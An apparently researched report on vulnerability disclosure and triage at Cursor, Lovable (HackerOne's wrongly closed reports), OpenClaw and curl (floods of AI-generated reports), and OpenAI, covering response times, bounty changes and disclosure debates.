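The Hacker News reported that there was no patch on 15 July, but this was not based on a test of the latest version. Garraghan told the site that Mindgard had last checked the flaw on 30 April, in version 3.2.16. Version 3.11 had been out since 10 July. Mindgard's claim that the flaw survived in the "latest tested version" was true but relied on a ten-week-old test, and readers could easily have taken it to mean the latest release. A quick test before publication would have settled whether users were still at risk.

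Ofonagoro also dates Mindgard's report to 14 December, a day earlier than Mindgard's own log, which is the better source. Mindgard is less reliable on the number of releases Cursor issued in the meantime, giving "197+" in one part of its post and "more than 70" in another. The higher figure may include minor builds, but Mindgard does not explain the difference. Neither figure can be taken as a count of versions with the flaw, because Mindgard tested none after April.

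Publication, or the prospect of it, probably hastened the repair. Cursor had not replied for months, and then made a public statement within a day. Even if the repair dates from 13 July, Mindgard had told HackerOne six weeks earlier that it would publish. But Cursor has not said when its engineers began work, so they may have started before that.

The lack of a clear notice caused a practical problem for one customer. Posting as NIEREIN in *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, they wrote that their security team had paused the use of Cursor after the disclosure. The team needed a statement from the vendor because press coverage would not satisfy a security review. Cursor first sent a link to its forum post, which still described Workspace Trust as the control. But the customer's test suggested that a recent version no longer ran the planted program even with Workspace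 Trust off, and they asked whether the code had changed.

Cursor's reply confirmed that it had. The company called the customer's criticism of its communication fair and promised to work on it. Cursor says on its security page that it emails affected users about critical incidents, so it may not have considered this one critical. Between the June and August copies of that page, Cursor added three security and AI certifications but left its paragraph on reporting vulnerabilities unchanged. The August copy still did not mention the bounty or its scope.

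The CVE record is only a partial substitute for a vendor's notice. VulnCheck last updated it on 28 July, before Cursor named a safe version. The field that scanning tools use to identify products lists only version 3.2.16, so a tool that relies on it would miss the older version Mindgard reported in December. Elsewhere, the record treats every unlisted version as affected, which would wrongly include the repaired ones.

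## Lovable, 2026: valid reports closed before the company saw them

HackerOne reopened Mindgard's report about Cursor on the day Mindgard objected to its closure. In early 2026, several people also reported a flaw in Lovable through HackerOne. Lovable says HackerOne's triagers closed all these reports without passing them on, because Lovable's instructions described the flaw as normal behaviour. Lovable fixed the flaw within two hours of a finder complaining in public.

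Lovable is a Swedish start-up whose product builds apps and websites from plain-language descriptions, so its customers don't need to know how to program. It launched in November 2024. By April 2026 it had eight million users and a valuation of $6.6 billion, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*.

### What other users could read

A Lovable project has separate visibility settings for who can visit the finished website and who can open the project in Lovable's editor, where they can read its source code and the customer's conversation with the AI. Lovable admits in *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026) that many customers thought "public" referred only to the website. In Lovable's early days, every project on the free plan was public, and customers had to pay to make one private.

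In March 2025 Lovable stopped outsiders from reading the chats and code of public projects, and in November 2025 it made all new projects private by default. On 3 February 2026, a change to its permissions system accidentally undid the March restriction, a kind of mistake programmers call a regression. Anyone with a Lovable account and a link to a public project could again read its chats and code.

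The finder who went public, known on X as weezerOSINT, said that customers had pasted error logs and login details into their chats. Some source code contained passwords for the project's database, which could expose the records of people who had never used Lovable. The Next Web names one affected project, run by the Danish nonprofit Connected Women in AI, whose data included names, job titles and payment-account numbers. Lovable's statement mentions only the chats and source code, which the flaw exposed directly, and leaves out what a stranger could reach with a password found in them.

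### How long the flaw lasted

| Period in 2026 | Days | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February to 20 April | 76 | How long other users could read the chats and code |
| 22 February to 20 April | 57 | How long the flaw stayed open after the first valid report |
| 3 March to 20 April | 48 | How long it stayed open after the report that later drew attention |

Customers need the first figure to tell whether they were at risk. The Next Web's headline gives 48 days of exposure, which is four weeks too short.

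The 57-day figure is the best measure of how badly triage failed. Nobody reported the flaw during the first 19 days of the exposure, so only Lovable's own testing could have caught it then. After 22 February, people working on Lovable's behalf had a correct report.

One finder waited 48 days, three days longer than CERT/CC's limit. That finder described the 3 March report as the first. They may have meant their own first report, or may not have known of the earlier one, since finders can't normally see each other's unpublished reports.

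It is less clear when Lovable's two hours began. The company dates the public complaint to 20 April, but *Lovable denies mass data breach* (Dharampal-Hornby, 2026), published that day, dates it to 19 April and reports that Lovable replied several hours later. Either way, the repair was quick because Lovable only had to reverse its own change.

### How outsourced triage works

Vendors pay platforms to read reports because most are invalid. HackerOne, which sells this service, puts the share at 60 to 80 per cent. The steps below come from HackerOne's sales page and its *How Hai Triage Works*, which describes the process as of November 2026.

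1. The vendor tells HackerOne which products are in scope, supplies any accounts needed for testing and explains how it wants reports handled. This usually takes a few weeks.
2. When a report arrives, an AI system checks it, typically within 5 to 15 minutes. The system can forward the report for validation, ask the finder for more information, close the report or leave it to a human analyst.
3. An analyst tries to reproduce the flaw. The analyst can put questions to the finder or leave the vendor a private comment, which HackerOne expects the vendor to answer within two business days.
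4. If the report seems valid, the analyst writes a summary, suggests a severity and a payment, and passes it to the vendor.
5. If it doesn't, the analyst closes it and gives a reason.

The vendor's staff don't have to do anything about a closed report. HackerOne says that every submission appears in the customer's inbox, so Lovable's security team could probably have read the closed reports, but companies buy this service so that their own staff don't have to read them.

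The AI system may have been able to do less when the Lovable reports arrived. In February 2026, HackerOne's *Agentic Validation* described a system that identified likely duplicates but did not close them automatically. Lovable attributes the closures to HackerOne's triagers and does not mention AI.

Closing a report can also affect the finder's reputation score on the platform. HackerOne's *Report States* defines the labels as follows.

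| Label | Meaning | Effect on the finder's score |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Somebody has already reported the flaw, or the vendor already knew about it | Up 2 if the original is resolved, none if it is informative, down 5 if it is not applicable |
| Informative | The information is valid but requires no action; also used for out-of-scope reports and accepted risks | None |
| Not applicable | The report shows no reproducible flaw and no effect on security | Down 5 |

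HackerOne has no separate label for "intended behaviour", so a triager who believes a product is working as designed might close the report as "informative" or "not applicable". Lovable has not said which labels its finders' reports received.

A triager can confirm within minutes that one customer can read another's chats, but no test will show whether the vendor meant to allow it. GitHub, for example, deliberately lets anyone read the code in a public project. The vendor therefore has to tell triagers who should be able to see what, and update them whenever that changes.

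### Instructions that were eleven months out of date

Lovable did not tell HackerOne about the change it made in March 2025. Its documents for HackerOne still described visible chats in public projects as intended, and they were almost eleven months out of date when the first report arrived. The error probably did little harm until February 2026, because outsiders couldn't read the chats and had nothing to report. Then the regression made the chats visible again, so a triager who tested the first report would have seen the behavior that Lovable's documents described as intended.

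Triagers also have little time to question their instructions. In *HackerOne’s In-Depth Approach to Vulnerability Triage and Validation*, an undated company post, Ockers writes that just over 45 analysts handle more than 4,000 reports a week. That is about 18 reports per analyst each working day, although many must be quick to dismiss.

Lovable is mainly to blame for the closures and accepts this in its statement. But HackerOne's process lets analysts ask the vendor questions, and several reports of the same problem within two months gave them good reason to do so. The Stack, The Next Web and Dharampal-Hornby don't quote HackerOne in their coverage, and the explanation of what its triagers did comes entirely from Lovable, its customer.

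The finder's account also conflicts with Lovable's. In posts quoted in The Stack's *Lovable spews user data, says chats were meant to be publicly accessible*, weezerOSINT said the report of 3 March had been marked "triaged". On HackerOne, this means somebody has validated the report and escalated it for repair. If the report was triaged, Lovable's claim that every report was closed without reaching its security team is wrong or incomplete. Both accounts could be partly true, because HackerOne allows a triaged report to be closed as duplicate or informative after further review, though it calls this rare.

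The finder also concluded that Lovable had acted on the March report by repairing the flaw for new projects only, because a project created in April was protected while an older one was still open. The Next Web repeated this as fact, but Lovable had made new projects private by default in November 2025, so an April project would have been closed to strangers anyway. The Next Web also reports that the flaw affected projects created before November 2025, which fits the change in default better than a repair in March. The "triaged" label is stronger evidence against Lovable's account, and the report's history on HackerOne would show whether the finder was right about the label.

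### How the duplicate label hid the problem

According to The Stack, researchers tried to report the flaw again only days before the public complaint, but their report was closed as a duplicate. HackerOne's *Agentic Duplicate Detection* describes a system that searches for duplicates by comparing a new report with the programme's earlier ones. It compares their wording, meaning and technical details, such as the part of the product affected.

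Closing duplicate reports normally saves a vendor time, since ten reports of one flaw require only one repair. It works badly when the first report was wrongly closed as intended behaviour. The triager handling the second report has to decide only whether it describes the same flaw. If it does, the triager can close it without reconsidering whether the behaviour is intended, and a third report can then be matched to two closed reports.

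Closing duplicates this way also makes it easy to overlook how many people have found the flaw. As with Windsurf, several independent reports suggested that attackers might know of it too. Repeated complaints about readable chats should have made Lovable doubt that its customers understood what "public" meant. Lovable refers to "multiple" reports in its statement but doesn't give a number.

The duplicate label can also mislead finders, who may reasonably assume that the vendor knows about the flaw and is fixing it, and so may wait longer before publishing. HackerOne encourages vendors to link a duplicate to the original report or give details of the earlier discovery. A note that the original report of the Lovable flaw had been closed as intended behaviour would have allowed the finder to dispute that decision.

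Vendors can reduce the risk by checking the platform's decisions. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* tells the company's security engineers to "trust but verify" HackerOne's validation, and to work out for themselves whether a report describes a feature, a duplicate or a real flaw. That would have helped Lovable only if its staff had also checked reports that HackerOne had closed. Reconsidering an "intended behaviour" decision whenever a second person reports the same thing would take less work.

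### From denial to apology

Lovable's first reply on X was "We did not suffer a data breach". It called the visible data "intentional behaviour", according to The Next Web, and blamed its documentation for not explaining what "public" meant. It also compared its public projects with those on GitHub. The comparison explains the original design, which Lovable had abandoned almost 13 months earlier. Whoever wrote the reply may have had the same outdated idea of the product as the triagers.

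Later that day, Lovable admitted that it had "accidentally re-enabled" access to the chats in February. It said that HackerOne had closed the reports because its staff thought the access was intended. This was true but did not explain why they thought so. By the evening, Lovable had conceded that blaming the documentation was "not enough" and had thanked the finders.

The statement of 22 April is much better. Lovable gives the dates of the exposure, says the reports were closed because of its own documents, and calls its first response "dismissive". It also corrects the date when new projects became private by default, from December 2025 to November. Lovable doesn't address the finder's claim that one report had been marked "triaged".

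### Lovable's promised changes

By 22 April, Lovable had reversed the February change and updated its public explanation of the visibility settings. It also said it had finished making old public projects private, except for its own templates and projects whose owners chose to share them, but elsewhere in the same post it said this work was still under way.

Lovable was also still contacting owners of public projects about the new settings, retraining HackerOne's triagers and restructuring the triage process, and checking which projects other users had opened during the 76 days. It is unclear whether Lovable finished these tasks. Outsiders can test whether a stranger's account can still read a project, but only Lovable and HackerOne can confirm the retraining. The check of opened projects matters most to customers, because they could learn from it whether someone else had seen a password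 in their code.

Lovable's most useful promise is to update the triage documents automatically whenever a product change affects access to customers' data. Such a rule would have corrected the documents in March 2025, when Lovable deliberately closed the chats, and HackerOne would have had no reason to treat the February regression as intended. Lovable also said its own security team was re-reviewing all past reports, which could reveal other flaws that triagers had wrongly dismissed.

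### The 2025 reports about customers' apps

Lovable accepted responsibility for the 2026 flaw because it was in Lovable's own platform. A year earlier, it had disputed a report about apps its customers had built.

Many of these apps keep their data in Supabase, a hosted database service. The visitor's browser connects directly to the database, and access rules in the database decide which records each visitor may see. If the rules are missing or too loose, strangers can read other people's records and sometimes change them. Semafor's *The hottest new vibe coding startup Lovable is a sitting duck* quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, on this design: "The odds of doing it correctly are extremely low."

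Matt Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) describes how he found the problem on 20 March 2025 in Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. The site exposed the email addresses of about 500 people. Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then scanned the home pages of 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase and found inadequate rules in 170 of them (10.3 per cent). Both worked for Replit, a competitor, so they had a commercial interest in the result. But Replit's customers have had similar trouble. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found sensitive corporate data in about 5,000 publicly accessible items built with tools from Lovable, Replit and two other companies.

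Palmer emailed Lovable on 21 March 2025, and the company confirmed receipt three days later. Palmer says it never gave a proper answer. On 14 April an engineer at Palantir, a data-analysis company, published the same problem after finding it independently. Palmer and Low wrote again that day and set a 45-day deadline. Palmer's advisory, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), lists a "vendor response" on 15 April but does not describe it.

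On 24 April Lovable released a security scanner. Palmer objected that it checked only whether an app had any access rules, and so could reassure owners whose rules were wrong. A month later he was still able to add a false payment record to Linkable. He published on 29 May, 69 days after his first email.

Lovable disputes the resulting CVE record on the grounds that each customer "accepts a responsibility" for protecting their own app's data, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. That entry still listed the dispute when it was last changed on 15 April 2026, five days before Lovable's other flaw became public.

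Lovable has a point, because only the customer knows which data should be public. A shop wants strangers to read its price list but not its orders. But Lovable sells to people who can't write access rules and may not know that such rules exist. In April 2025, according to Semafor, it also told customers that a site built with its product was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", although it advised a human security review for sensitive data. A customer who believed the site was secure would have seen little reason to pay for a review.

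Lovable also has a practical reason to accept these reports, whoever is at fault. A finder with a list of 170 leaking apps would otherwise have to trace the owner of each one, and many owners probably have no contact address for security reports. Lovable can contact them all and change the code its product generates.

In February 2026, Taimur Khan found 16 flaws in an education app that Lovable had featured on its Discover page. The Next Web reports that the app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts. One flaw reversed the login check, so the app blocked registered users and admitted strangers. Khan wrote to Lovable's support channel, where somebody closed the ticket without replying. Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable* relays Khan's argument that a platform should be responsible for apps that it generates and promotes.

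The problem was still widespread in November 2026. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports that the German security company Crissy Field and the newspaper Handelsblatt examined 34,545 Lovable projects that used Supabase. They found that 24,664 projects sent database records to visitors who had not logged in, and that 7,403 of those projects exposed records with email addresses. Many of the records may be meant for the public, and some of the addresses were contact details or test data, so neither figure is a count of leaks. The sample also wasn't representative, and Crissy Field sells security reviews. But the researchers also found more than a thousand records with passport numbers, which hardly anyone would publish on purpose.

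Lovable called this an industry-wide problem, and its documentation still makes customers responsible for their apps' security. Lovable now runs a quick scan for missing access rules whenever a customer publishes an app, but customers have to start the more thorough scan themselves.

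## OpenClaw, 2026: more reports than a small team can read

Lovable paid HackerOne to read its reports, but the maintainers of OpenClaw, a free AI agent, had to read their own. Most of them have other jobs, and they had 1,309 reports to deal with between 10 January and 30 April 2026.

Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw in Vienna in November 2025 as a weekend project. The assistant runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps. Many users give it access to their email, calendar and files, so a flaw can expose much of their private life. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history, with about 388,000 stars (users' bookmarks) by 26 August 2026. Steinberger joined OpenAI in early 2026, and the project began moving to a foundation.

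### The count

Steinberger gave the figures on OpenClaw's blog, in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*. They cover GitHub security advisories, which start as private reports and become public if the maintainers publish them.

| Severity | Reports | Published | Closed as invalid | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 109 | 14 | 95 | 87% |
| All others | 1,200 | 521 | 651 | 54% |
| Total | 1,309 | 535 | 746 | 57% |

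The other 28 were presumably still open. Steinberger concludes that the closer a report's rating is to critical, the more likely it is to be nonsense. The real difference between ratings may be smaller, because the maintainers may have lowered the ratings of some valid reports before publishing them. That would have moved those reports out of the top row, while rejected reports probably kept the ratings their finders chose.

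Many of the rejected reports described intended behavior, for example that the agent runs commands, that plugins execute code, or that an optional mode is dangerous. But there were also many real flaws, with 535 advisories published in less than four months. In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, Fort reports that the security company AISLE found 15 of the first 73 with its AI system. The worst of those 15 let an anonymous caller get past the list of approved callers and use the agent's tools.

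### What the reports cost to read

A popular open-source project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, gave these estimates in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. He suggested a report might take a maintainer two to eight hours.

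OpenClaw received an average of 11.9 reports a day over the 110 days, or 83 a week. The table applies Robinson's two figures for time per report to this volume, along with a much lower figure of 27 minutes. HackerOne's analysts have that long for each report if they each handle 18 in an eight-hour day.

| Time per report | Hours of work a day | Full-time staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 5 | 1 |
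| 2 hours | 24 | 4 |
| 8 hours | 95 | 17 |

The estimates may differ so much partly because they cover different work. The HackerOne figure excludes repairs. Robinson didn't say whether his hours include them, and he was speaking about open-source projects in general. A triager can dismiss a report that "plugins execute code" in a minute, while a real fault in the permission system might take days.

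The daily average is also lower than the peak rate. Steinberger mentions fifteen reports a day and says the number had dropped significantly by the end of April. Some of the reports came from people close to the project, who could answer questions and help with repairs. Of the first 73 published advisories, the second-largest number came from Vincent Koc, who is now OpenClaw's chief architect.

A start-up with one security engineer would fall behind at a fraction of this volume. Suppose the engineer can spend 20 hours a week on reports and each takes two hours, which is enough time for ten. If fifteen arrive every week, the backlog after twelve weeks is sixty reports, or six weeks' work. Unless somebody sorts the queue by severity, a finder who then reports a serious flaw will wait almost all of CERT/CC's 45 days for an answer. If each report took eight hours, the two or three a week that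 Robinson considers normal for a popular project would fill the engineer's 20 hours.

Small firms are already seeing such increases. The operator of Scanii, a malware-scanning service, wrote on Hacker News that reports to its programme had risen from perhaps five a month to five a day since the start of 2026. The new reports were well written but clearly AI-generated and very poor.

### Why the number rose

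AI tools have made reports easy to produce, but maintainers still have to check them. OpenClaw has added to the problem because anyone can set it to search other projects for flaws and submit the results. Robinson told Axios that many senders now lack the knowledge to answer a maintainer's follow-up questions. Collin Funk complained in a mailing-list thread archived by Openwall (2026) that AI-assisted reports are often too long and tend to exaggerate a bug's importance. Such a report takes longer to disprove than a short, vague one.

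Maintainers have also become easier to reach. According to Open Source Security (2026), Linux distributions used to coordinate much of this work among themselves. Finders now often go straight to the projects, partly because GitHub has made that simple.

People also report flaws to get credit. Steinberger calls every CVE number against OpenClaw "a career trophy". Fort's post includes a "leaderboard" of finders with AISLE at the top. The flaws were real, but the leaderboard is also advertising for the company. Koc told GitHub that OpenClaw's maintainers have also seen people copy other contributors' code submissions to collect the badges that marked somebody as trustworthy.

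Bounties pay only for valid reports, but that hardly deters someone who can generate fifty reports in an afternoon and needs only one to succeed. Steinberger doesn't list payment among the reasons OpenClaw gets so many reports. The best evidence on the effect of payment comes from an older project, curl.

### curl without a bounty

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, in *The pressure*, estimates that there are perhaps thirty billion copies in use. From April 2019 curl paid for valid reports with money from the Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded pool for open-source projects. Finders earned more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. In earlier years, more than 15 per cent of reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5 per cent. Stenberg ended the payments on 31 January 2026,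 hoping to remove the incentive to send in "made up lies".

Money was probably only part of the cause. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that the number of reports to those projects had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg said people could still only speculate about why curl suffered more.

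The curl project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, but it returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports. Stenberg complained, among other things, that GitHub does not let a project publish the reports it rejects. OpenClaw's reports are on GitHub, so outsiders cannot check whether its maintainers were right to close 746 of them.

*High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by April the junk was no longer a problem, and 15 to 16 per cent of reports were again real vulnerabilities. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Since the share that were real had also at least tripled, the team had at least six times as many flaws to repair. For each one, the team has to write a patch, work out when the mistake entered the code, draft an advisory and keep the finder informed. Stenberg was soon spending almost all his working time on reports,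 and his wife told him she was worried about his hours.

Ending the bounty may have deterred some junk reports, but it probably doesn't explain why the remaining reports got so much better. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau on a similar change at the Linux kernel's security list, and Tarreau does not mention payment. The list used to get two or three reports a week. By early 2026 it was getting five to ten a day, most of them correct, and had to bring in more maintainers. Better AI models more likely explain the change at both projects.

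In July, curl stopped accepting reports. Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the form would close on 1 July and reopen on 3 August, and that the team would also ignore security email. As a CVE Numbering Authority, curl is supposed to respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours. Stenberg accepted the risk of missing that deadline, and no such case arose. One report reached his private address, and he ignored it. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because the maintainers rested and caught up on other work. He conceded that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited.

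In October, curl brought a release forward by a few weeks because of a vulnerability reported after the closure, the project's first flaw rated high severity since 2023 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). If somebody had tried to report it on 1 July, the closure would have delayed the report by more than a month.

### Other programmes that cut back

The Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking new submissions on 27 March 2026. It had spent 80 per cent of its reward money on finding flaws and 20 per cent on fixing them, and HackerOne, its host, said AI-assisted research was changing the balance between finding and fixing. Node.js, which had paid finders from that pool since 2016, announced in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* that it would stop paying for reports but continue to accept them. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, also stopped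 paying and now treats low-effort reports as spam, according to heise's *Due to AI*.

Google went further at about the same time and stopped accepting AI-generated submissions to its reward programme for open-source software, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Scanii has a similar ban. Stenberg says almost every report to curl now involves AI and most are good, which makes such bans hard to defend. Under a ban, someone who uses AI to find a real flaw has to either hide how they found it or leave it unreported.

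### Remedies and how well they worked

OpenClaw's maintainers used a file called SECURITY.md to define who is trusted and what the software is supposed to do. OpenClaw is designed for one trusted person per agent, so anyone who shares an agent also shares its access to files and accounts. A maintainer can close a bad report by pointing to the relevant line, and a careful finder can check the file before reporting. This probably saved a lot of time, but Steinberger gives no monthly figures, and he attributes the fall in reports to hardening of the whole system.

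A trust model can also lead maintainers to dismiss a real danger, or go out of date, as Lovable's triage instructions did. In August, OpenClaw 2.0 added sessions that several people can share, although the project had advised groups to use separate agents if their members didn't trust each other. It also added a sandbox to contain untrusted code but left it off by default. Both details come from *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), ClawBeat's summary of an article in The Register. The maintainers will have to decide whether a leak between two people in one session is a flaw or expected behaviour.

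Another remedy is to require steps or code that reproduce the flaw. Steinberger prefers a clumsy report with a real reproduction to a polished one without, and Scanii now requires a video. The clearest test of this idea involved OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that looks for flaws in open-source software. According to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026), the service sends AI-written reports that no human has reviewed, but only to projects that sign up.

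On 5 November curl received 45 vulnerability reports from the scanner, each with a reproduction. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. Following the advice in the last report would have created the flaw it described. Since 41 of the 45 reports described something that needed fixing, they were far better than the 2025 reports of invented flaws. But the reproductions did not show whether a bug mattered for security, and the maintainers spent days deciding that. Requiring a reproduction would also exclude some real AI flaws, because they don't appear on every attempt.

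AI can help with the sorting too. OpenClaw uses a tool called ClawSweeper on ordinary bug reports and code submissions, but Steinberger doesn't say how often it is wrong. In the mailing-list debate that Bachmeyer took part in, ROI AI called AI filtering of security reports "both trivial and extremely effective" but gave no figures. Results have been less encouraging for another OpenClaw filter, an automated check that flags suspicious add-ons on its marketplace, ClawHub. In one month the team closed more than 700 moderation issues, and about 460 were appeals from authors whose work the check had wrongly flagged. Those authors had a reason to appeal, but a finder whose security report is wrongly filtered out may give up or publish the flaw.

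By OpenClaw's own count, a triager who deleted every report marked critical would have been right 87 per cent of the time but would have thrown away 14 critical flaws. Even a filter that wrongly rejected only 5 per cent of the 535 valid reports would have lost about 27. A team can measure such errors by having a person reread a random sample of the rejections. Rereading one in twenty of OpenClaw's rejections would have added 37 reports to the team's reading, or about one every three days.

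Larger firms have given OpenClaw both staff and tools. Tencent provided full-time maintainers and direct contact with its own security team, NVIDIA gave engineering time, and OpenAI supplied computing and a tool that looks for flaws. By the end of April, the project had decided all but 28 of its 1,309 reports. That is impressive for a team made up mostly of volunteers, though it is impossible to say how much the borrowed staff contributed. Few projects can expect such help, and a start-up selling a closed product is even less likely to get it. Stenberg wanted more companies to fund curl but expected his team to handle the flood of reports alone, and no new customers bought a support contract during the July closure.

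The most promising remedy is for the finder to do more of the work. In June OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits launched a programme in which engineers help with repairs and review AI findings before maintainers see them (OpenAI, *Patch the Planet*, 2026). SecurityWeek reported that the researchers also remove duplicates, and that more than 30 projects had joined. At OpenClaw, one of the participants, Trail of Bits' work produced 27 private advisories and 24 confirmed flaws, none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). That is far better than the 41 per cent of OpenClaw's earlier reports that ended in publication. But Trail of Bits is a team of specialists working with the project, so its success is weak evidence of what an unknown finder with an AI tool would achieve.

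A machine-written patch saves less time than it might seem to. Many of the scanner's reports to curl came with a suggested patch. Some patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg described the results. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* announced that an automated system had confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and written patches for them at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. If each patch took two hours to review, one maintainer would need 47 full working weeks.

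### OpenAI's plan for the most serious flaws

In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a procedure for critical flaws in widely used software. It grew out of two months' work on a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language behind perhaps 70 per cent of websites, which could let attackers run their own code on those sites. The security firm Calif found one of them with an OpenAI model, and Wiz independently found both. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

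1. The maintainers, finders and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a repair. They also use AI models to look for ways around the repair and for similar flaws.
2. Organisations that protect many others, such as hosting companies and software distributors, get early notice so that they can prepare.
3. The responders bring in governments. For PHP, these included CISA, White House offices and foreign partners.
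4. Once the repair and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell a wider group of distributors and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and help operators install the repair.

The maintainers decide which organisations hear about a flaw early. They consider whether an organisation protects others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep the flaw secret. Each organisation should get only the details it needs for its part of the work.

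*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that participants in the PHP response almost kept the flaws secret until the patches were ready, but that the process "broke down" at the moment of release. Many sites had gone offline as a precaution before companies around the world rushed to install the patches on 21 October. Every group told about a flaw early is another possible source of a leak. OpenAI acknowledges that even limited details can reveal a flaw, and is asking for advice on how to balance early notice against that risk and how long the secrecy should last.

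A project like OpenClaw would need this plan only a few times a year, if at all. It does not help a team sort through twelve reports a day, because it starts after somebody has identified the serious one.

### Whether finders are still owed an answer

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for Google's Go programming language, taught new colleagues that maintainers may ignore an ordinary bug report, but that someone who reports a security flaw privately is doing them a favour. The maintainers owe that person a prompt reply, regular updates and credit.

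In June, Valsorda (2026) argued in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that the favour had lost most of its value. In his view, language models are now as good as almost any security researcher, so maintainers can find the same flaws themselves. Attackers can too, which makes the finder's silence worth less. Maintainers are short of time to work out which findings are real, and a stranger can't help much with that. Days earlier, Valsorda had told colleagues that curl's July closure went too far, but by the time he wrote the post, he could no longer argue that answering reports was the best way to protect users.

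William Woodruff, another maintainer, whose reply Valsorda quotes, triages well over a dozen reports a week and now relies much less on coordinated disclosure. He wrote that a project can ban anyone who sends junk and wait for a better report of the same flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) covers Anil Madhavapeddy's related argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so embargoes protect users less and projects have to release fixes faster.

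The critics' best point is that a critical flaw does as much damage as before. One commenter on Hacker News argued that AI tools are working through a backlog of easy flaws, and that reports will become rarer and more valuable once it is gone. Another wrote that what mattered was always the finder's care in demonstrating and explaining the harm, not the discovery. Juho Forsén, who has reported many flaws in Go, wanted maintainers to put more effort into relationships with individual finders. Valsorda doubted that this would be worthwhile often enough.

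Valsorda also overstates how widely the best tools are available, as he partly admits in a footnote. He expects free models to catch up within one to three months, but until then a flaw found with a restricted model may be hard for attackers to find. The PHP flaws were found through a programme that gives open-source projects access to such models. In that case an embargo still protects people, although Wiz's independent discovery suggests it should be short.

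The two sides are closer than the title of Valsorda's post suggests. He agreed with Frederik Braun, another commenter, that very severe reports and those from trusted people still need special handling. curl now does something similar. In October it kept the details of its high-severity flaw secret until the fix was ready, but by November it was assessing many reports in public, where anyone could help. But somebody has to read a report before deciding how to treat it. Giving priority to familiar names saves time but disadvantages a newcomer with a serious finding.

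Valsorda's argument is also about open-source projects, whose code anyone can examine and whose maintainers are often unpaid. It is a much weaker excuse for a company such as Cursor, which charges for its product and can hire someone to read security reports.

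## OpenAI and Anthropic: confidentiality terms and legal protection

OpenAI and Anthropic have the money and staff to answer security reports. People who report flaws have still had problems with both companies, mostly over when they are allowed to publish their findings and how far they may go to prove a flaw is real.

### A mistaken report and a late reply

On 29 May 2025, a finder emailed OpenAI to say that one of its models seemed to be leaking other users' chats. The finder had asked the model to transcribe long audio recordings. It sometimes returned fluent text on unrelated subjects in several languages instead of a transcript. Some passages read like replies to a stranger's question, and one was a detailed financial report on a little-known company in Kazakhstan.

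OpenAI sent only an automatic acknowledgement. The finder wrote again on 10 June. On 15 July, 47 days after the first email, the finder publicly warned users not to share sensitive material with OpenAI's models, but left out the details needed to reproduce the problem.

The finder had used a published email address. A copy of OpenAI's security.txt file from April 2025 lists the company's Bugcrowd bounty page and gives email as an alternative. The finder chose email because they understood the Bugcrowd terms to forbid any discussion of a flaw, even after OpenAI had fixed it.

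OpenAI's security staff replied the day after the warning appeared and said no data had leaked. When a recording exceeded the model's limit, a bug discarded all of it, so the model received an empty query. A language model given an empty query starts from a more or less random word and continues from there, and the result can look like half of a real conversation.

The evidence favours OpenAI's explanation. The finder first said the Kazakh company's figures were real, but later checked them against public filings and found they didn't match. Most were also suspiciously round. The finder accepted the explanation and apologised for calling the text a leak.

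The warning had alarmed people about a leak that did not exist, which is a fair argument for letting a vendor check a claim before anyone publishes it. But OpenAI had almost seven weeks to check this one, and its staff admitted they had been slow. A short reply in June would probably have prevented the warning.

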